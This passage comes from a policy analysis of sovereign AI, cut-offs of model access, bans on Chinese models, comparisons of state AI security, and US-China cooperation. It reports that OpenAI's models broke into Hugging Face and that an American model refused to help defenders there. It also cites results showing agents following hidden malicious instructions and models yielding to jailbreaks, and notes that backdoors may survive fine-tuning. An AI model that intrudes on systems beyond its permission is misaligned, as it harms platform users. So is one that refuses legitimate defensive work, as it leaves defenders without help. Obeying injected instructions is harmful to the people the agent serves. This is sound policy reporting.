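Customers can lose access to a model more suddenly than inspectors can. Days after the order of 12 June, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and produced little beyond general remarks on cooperation. Technology and security executives from the United States and elsewhere signed a letter asking the US government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future.

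The timing made the cut-off more damaging to trust. On 2 June, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations. Ten days later it had to withdraw the new version from all of them.

American companies can promise to resist such orders. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The pledge is useful because foreign customers have little standing to challenge an American order. But a hospital that loses its software needs it back within days, and a lawsuit might take months.

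The European Commission had also just announced a package on "technological sovereignty". It includes a strategy for open-source tools developed in the EU and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. The shutdown can't have caused the package, since one that size takes much longer than a few days to prepare, but the shutdown did give supporters an example that was easy to explain to voters.

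Sovereign AI generally means keeping models, data and computing under domestic control, but the term is hard to define. A country may control one of these and import the others, and Thales UK, one of the companies planning Britain's "fully sovereign" frontier model, belongs to a French group.

### Regional models and borrowed foundations

Governments outside Europe and the United States have usually chosen smaller projects. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT for Latin America in February 2026, in connection with the region's first supercomputing centre. Southeast Asia has SEA-LION, India has Sarvam, and the Gulf states have ALLaM and Falcon. These models can serve local languages better than American products, and governments can train them on records they would not send abroad.

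Many such projects start from someone else's weights. UlizaLlama, a Swahili model, builds on Meta's Llama, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This saves most of the cost of training, but fine-tuning may not remove a bias or backdoor planted during the original training.

RUSI notes that Chinese open-weight models are already popular abroad. Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

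Running an open-weight model is affordable for most governments. Suppose a ministry has 20,000 staff who each make 20 requests a day, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It needs 400 million tokens in an eight-hour day:

400,000,000 / (8 × 3,600) ≈ 13,900 tokens per second

If one server with eight advanced chips can produce 5,000 tokens a second for many users at once, three servers would meet the average demand and six would leave room for busy periods. They might cost a few million dollars, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. American export controls could prevent the ministry from buying more chips later, but would not disable the ones it already owned.

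The ministry's access to the newest version is less certain than its access to the version it already has. China's draft catalogue provides for automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted models, but the government could change that policy. Developers could also decide, for commercial reasons, to stop publishing their best models. In either case, the ministry would keep the model it had, but that model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

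### Bans on Chinese models

Governments that worry about losing American models also worry about relying on Chinese ones. Early in 2025, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems and devices, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app over its handling of personal data. The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from its public administration that July. In the United States, several states and federal agencies imposed their own bans, and the defence act passed in December 2025 required the Department of War to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

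Some members of Congress want broader limits. The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A January 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have gone much further and banned imports of AI technology developed in China.

The best-known official evidence is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek from September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against American ones and reported these security results:

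- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.
- With a common jailbreaking method, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

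Hostile instructions are a serious danger for an agent that reads emails and can send files, so these results justify keeping the tested models away from such work. They are evidence of weak safeguards and political bias, but they do not show deliberate sabotage. They are also more than a year old, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to use American AI. De Mooy cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. If that continues, other countries will have less official evidence for deciding which newer Chinese models to trust.

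A ban on the DeepSeek app is easier to defend than a ban on DeepSeek's weights. People who use the app send their questions to a company that must obey Chinese law, but a ministry that runs the weights on its own isolated servers sends nothing to China. The ministry still has to consider that the model may write worse code in some circumstances, as CrowdStrike found, or may contain a backdoor that tests have missed.

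Those risks may be acceptable for an office that summarises public reports, but probably not for a power grid or an intelligence agency, where one hidden failure could do great harm. A general ban on Chinese weights would treat both cases alike and deprive small companies of cheap models. It would also be hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded the weights.

### How secure a state can be without a frontier developer

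A state without a frontier developer can choose among several imperfect arrangements.

| Source of AI | Who could cut it off | Who could see the state's data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model used over the internet | The company or the US government | The company, and US courts through orders to it | The service can stop overnight |
| American model installed in the country | The supplier, by withholding updates or permission | Mainly the state, if the system is isolated | Few developers will hand over their best weights |
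| Foreign open-weight model on domestic servers | Nobody, for the version already downloaded | The state | Possible hidden behaviour, and uncertain future versions |
| Model trained at home | Foreign chip makers, when the state wants to expand | The state | High cost and usually lower ability |

Such a state can protect its own records fairly well by running models on domestic servers. It can also ensure that it never loses AI altogether by keeping an open-weight model ready and practising the switch to it. Lohn estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, which suggests that a prepared ministry would lose some ability in a cut-off but could keep working. A ministry that has connected all its software to one American service could not switch so easily, even if a suitable model were free.

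The state will have much more trouble checking whether a foreign model is trustworthy. Even the model's developer may not be able to rule out a backdoor. The state can limit the damage a backdoor could do by restricting what the model may do, using models from different countries to check each other's work on important questions, and keeping people who can do the work without AI. These precautions also help when a model makes mistakes.

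A country will be least secure against an attacker who uses a stronger model than its defenders can get. If an American company uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, everyone can install the repair once it is released, including countries that never had access to the model. But a trusted partner in the United States may have been able to protect itself weeks earlier. Software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, may not benefit unless that country's engineers have access to the model too.

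Skill in testing models gives a smaller state some influence over who may examine and use the strongest ones. Britain gets early access partly because its institute can give companies useful findings, and an expert team costs much less than a frontier model. Several small states could share a team and, in return for its testing, ask for early access to protect critical infrastructure. A state with something AI developers need, such as chip-making equipment or a large market, can demand more. The Netherlands has both ASML, whose machines advanced chip makers depend on, and a vote on the EU's rules. Most countries have neither, and a downloaded model, a few servers and staff who can use them protect those countries better than a promise of continued access.

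## How to compare states' protection of AI

The United States has the leading closed models to protect, while Singapore builds its national model on weights that Alibaba published. Comparing how well the two protect their AI makes little sense without first specifying what each is protecting. The best-known comparisons of how states govern AI don't measure how well states protect models and data.

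### What the published comparisons measure

The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* examines the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and Singapore, as well as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7. For each, it describes the general approach, what the rules cover, how binding they are and whether they apply to defence. The strictest civil laws exempt military uses, but the Atlantic Council argues that civil laws can still affect defence. They can raise suppliers' costs or change which products companies make, and so what an army can buy. Courts can also interpret them in ways that limit what security agencies may do.

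The Atlantic Council then sorts the rules by how much attention defence officials should give them. Some deserve support now, others need officials' input while they are being developed, and the rest only need watching. This helps a defence ministry plan, but it doesn't show whether a spy could steal a developer's model weights. The text reflects the situation in early 2025 and deliberately leaves out controls on chips.

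*Techno-Federalism* (Wu, Harvard National Security Journal, December 2025) compares the laws and institutions of only two countries, the United States and China. Wu argues that both are drifting towards a fragmented system in which central governments, local governments and technology companies all regulate AI, and rejects the common picture of a contest between democracy and autocracy. American states write many of the important laws, while Chinese local authorities experiment under Beijing's supervision. Companies in both countries exploit the differences between local rules.

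Wu includes companies' informal norms as well as official rules. This is useful for studying security, because a comparison of statutes alone would miss the Chinese employers who reportedly collect researchers' passports. But Wu does not cover model theft separately and gives no scores.

The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rates 194 countries on their laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation. It relies largely on questionnaires that governments fill in themselves. The top tier has 46 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. A high score means a country has laws, response teams and plans, but it is weak evidence of how secure any particular company is. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the United States, yet security reviews reportedly put them at or just below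 level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale.

Stanford University's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators of AI strength, such as research papers, private investment and notable models. The United States' score would not change if a spy copied an American company's best model.

Anyone designing a new index for AI security would still have to decide how much each kind of protection counts. Suppose country A scores 9 out of 10 for preventing theft but 1 for secure access to models, while country B scores 5 for both. With equal weights, both average 5. If preventing theft counts for 70 per cent, A gets 6.6 and B still gets 5. If access counts for 70 per cent, A drops to 3.4. The ranking depends on this choice, and a country that relies on foreign models would reasonably choose differently from one that sells them.

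### Six questions

A comparison that keeps the answers separate avoids this problem. Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a state:

1. Which asset does it protect? This could be weights, research knowledge, data, or access to another country's models.
2. Against which threat? A rule against theft may do nothing about manipulation or a cut-off.
3. By which instrument? The answer should include the rule's date and whether it is in force.
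4. Who bears the duty? It may fall on developers, their customers, individual researchers or the state itself.
5. Are the rules public? A company can't prepare for a test it has never seen, and outsiders can't judge whether officials apply it fairly.
6. How does the state treat open-weight models? A state may guard closed models strictly but let developers publish similar ones.

The table gives each state's main answers as of early December 2026. Singapore represents states without a frontier developer.

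| Question | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Closed frontier models; bulk personal data | Technology, sensitive data and expertise | Frontier models on its market; personal data | Frontier models; early access for testing | National data; access to foreign models |
| Threat | Theft, distillation, foreign misuse | Transfer abroad; manipulated data | Cyberattack; foreign access to data | Cyberattack; dangerous abilities | Manipulation; loss of access |
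| Instrument | Voluntary reviews, private orders, data rules | Data law, registration, travel limits; draft licences | Binding law with fines | Voluntary code; agreements with developers | Voluntary guidelines |
| Who bears the duty | Willing developers; data sellers by law | Companies and researchers | Developers supplying the EU | Developers that agree | Mainly organisations that use AI |
| Public rules? | Partly; the review framework is secret | Partly; travel limits are informal | Yes | The code is; agreements only partly | Yes |
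| Open weights | No general export control | Automatic licences, in draft | Some exemptions, but not for systemic-risk models | No separate regime | A base for the national model |

A comparison can give completely different results depending on which asset it covers. The United States flatly bans sales of bulk genetic data to six countries, but no general federal law requires developers to protect their model weights from theft. A detailed study would therefore need a separate table for each asset. "Voluntary" also means different things in different countries. Singapore has no frontier developer to compel, whereas the United States has several, and its officials have mostly chosen to ask them for cooperation.

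### Why comparisons go wrong

Comparing only published texts can mislead a researcher, because some rules are secret or informal. The United States might appear to have no detailed procedure for reviewing models, when it has a secret framework that only some companies have read. China's informal travel limits cause the same problem. A researcher who finds no published rule in such cases should write "unknown" rather than "none", because "none" would assert that the country has no such rule.

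News reports can make drafts look like laws. When China proposed its new export catalogue in October, Chan's headline said the country "implements" restrictions, and a Global Times headline said it "adds" 40 technologies. A duty to register some exports began that day, but the licences and bans were only proposals. A Reuters report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), made the distinction clear. Studies can also describe rules that no longer exist. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal of the American controls on model weights from that January, so a study finished in between would now be out of date.

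A statute doesn't show how often officials impose its penalties. An EU fine of €600 million is a strong threat if the AI Office discovers most failures, but a company that thinks it has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught faces an expected fine of €30 million, which may be less than the cost of better security. Researchers could instead compare the number of inspections, orders and fines, but the AI Office has a short record because it gained its enforcement powers only in August.

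Counts of known thefts are even less reliable. If *N* is the number of thefts, *d* the share that victims detect and *r* the share of those that they report, the public will hear of this many:

Known thefts = *N* × *d* × *r*

If states were compared by publicly reported thefts, better detection would make a country look less secure, and so would public trials like Linwei Ding's. Suppose country A suffers 4 thefts, detects 3 and reports all 3, while country B suffers 20, detects 4 and reports 1. The public would hear of more thefts in A, although B had five times as many.

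States can mean different things by "AI safety". People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that in practice safety means security and control of information (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). A researcher who counts every Chinese rule on AI safety will therefore include many rules about what a chatbot may say, which don't protect models or data from theft.

### Are the United States and China converging?

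China has proposed a compute threshold that the United States used and then dropped. China's draft would require a licence to export a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the January 2025 controls on weights used it too. The United States had dropped both rules by May 2025. China proposed its threshold 17 months later, and by then the United States was relying on a classified test of cyber ability.

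The two governments' reasons for protecting AI are more alike than their thresholds, because China also worries about cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne, China's commerce ministry said its proposals were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Anthropic's Mythos worried both governments, and Chinese companies responded by trying to build their own versions.

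The United States and China also place more controls on people than they did a few years ago. The American order of June 2026 restricted what foreigners could use, while China reportedly limits where its own experts can travel.

Wu's argument about companies fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since Chinese employers reportedly enforce the travel limits and Anthropic had to work out for itself how to apply the June order. Wu's argument about fragmentation fits less well, because central governments issued both that order and the draft catalogue. Officials seem less willing to leave a model to local governments when they consider it a security matter.

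China and the United States increasingly differ in state ownership of AI companies. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that Chinese central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies that hope to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a supplier partly owned by the Chinese state. American officials, by contrast, have gained influence over developers mainly through orders, requests and contracts.

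Open-weight models are a larger difference, though perhaps not a permanent one. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, sees this as a long-term commitment to sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as weights. At the same conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models. However, news outlets reported that month that officials were considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones.

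Graylin and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the laboratories might not have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed, or the limits might have been narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft supports the last explanation, because it treats open-source releases leniently.

Whether Chinese developers release their models openly also depends on money. Graylin and colleagues found that these developers earn little from text models at home and increasingly rely on foreign customers, and that releasing weights for free helps attract them. The researchers were told that Alibaba keeps some models closed for business reasons. If more companies found that closed models earned more, the Chinese market could come to resemble the American one without any change in the law.

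The two countries are converging on some instruments, especially controls on cyber abilities and on people, but not on which models should stay closed.

### What states do together

In November 2023 British and American cybersecurity agencies published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 16 other countries endorsed. The guidelines covered the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Nearly three years before the American advisory on distillation, they warned that an attacker could reconstruct a model by taking its weights or by sending it questions. They also recommended cryptographic hashes to detect altered model files. The advice was voluntary, and China did not take part.

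The United States and China began more formal talks in September 2026, when they held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

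US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether a stolen model or a distillation campaign would count as an incident. Without a definition of an incident, the channel could still help in an obvious emergency, but each side could stay silent about anything embarrassing.

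After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not cover how developers protect their models. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

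A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November. Judging by *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026), the governments appear to be France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, and the companies promised mechanisms for shutting models down. The text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

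The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. But the call commits two leading American developers to share alerts about serious incidents. The EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so a promise of earlier warnings would be useful if the companies kept it.

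China has also created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Graylin and colleagues say that it concentrates on training and access to computing for developing countries, and that no major Western democracy joined. It may matter to states without frontier developers, but so far it has little to do with preventing theft.

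### Can rivals want each other's models to be secure?

A government usually benefits when its rival loses secrets, but not when a criminal gang gets them. If thieves stole an American model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, they could use it against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Both governments would therefore benefit if the developer protected it.

RAND's security levels roughly show how far this shared interest goes. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop criminals and individual insiders, but not the best state operations. Each government therefore has reason to want the other's developers to reach level 3, but much less reason to want them to reach levels 4 and 5, which would also keep out its own spies. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still at or just below level 3, China could gain from some improvement in their security even if it hopes to steal from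 them later.

The shared interest is also uneven, because the United States has less to gain from better security at Chinese AI companies than China has from better security at American ones. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so criminals don't need to steal them. Better security at Moonshot would protect the rest of the world only from misuse of its unreleased models.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how closely American and Chinese models are connected. An American developer's failure had put at risk a platform that Chinese companies also use, including Alibaba for its Qwen models. Graylin and colleagues recount that defenders at Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, after an American closed model refused to help.

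Rival states have cooperated before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules and signals for warships that met at close range. Neither navy had to trust the other or reveal how its ships worked. Graylin and colleagues report a proposal, made at the Shanghai conference, to apply the same idea to AI, with a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form and agreed levels of severity.

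In 1991 the US Congress went further and began paying to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, because it feared that other countries or terrorists would get them. That example fits AI less well, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and the United States had little need to copy its warheads. By contrast, American and Chinese developers each have models that the other country would like to understand.

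Some Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls make models less safe, because companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. This is plausible for tests that require running a model many times, but the developers also have an interest in getting more chips. Much of theft prevention, such as vetting staff and restricting access to weights, requires few chips.

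Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, and American sceptics think China's concessions give up little. Even an honest warning can be risky. If American officials told China that criminals had stolen a particular model, Chinese agencies might look for the criminals and try to buy a copy. The officials could instead say which software needed urgent repair, without saying who had the model. This would protect Chinese users while revealing much less.

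Published standards avoid most of these problems. Developers in both countries can read RAND's levels and the 2023 guidelines without a treaty, and neither government has to tell the other where its companies are weak. A level 3 standard would be the most useful to share, since it deals mainly with the thieves both governments want to stop.
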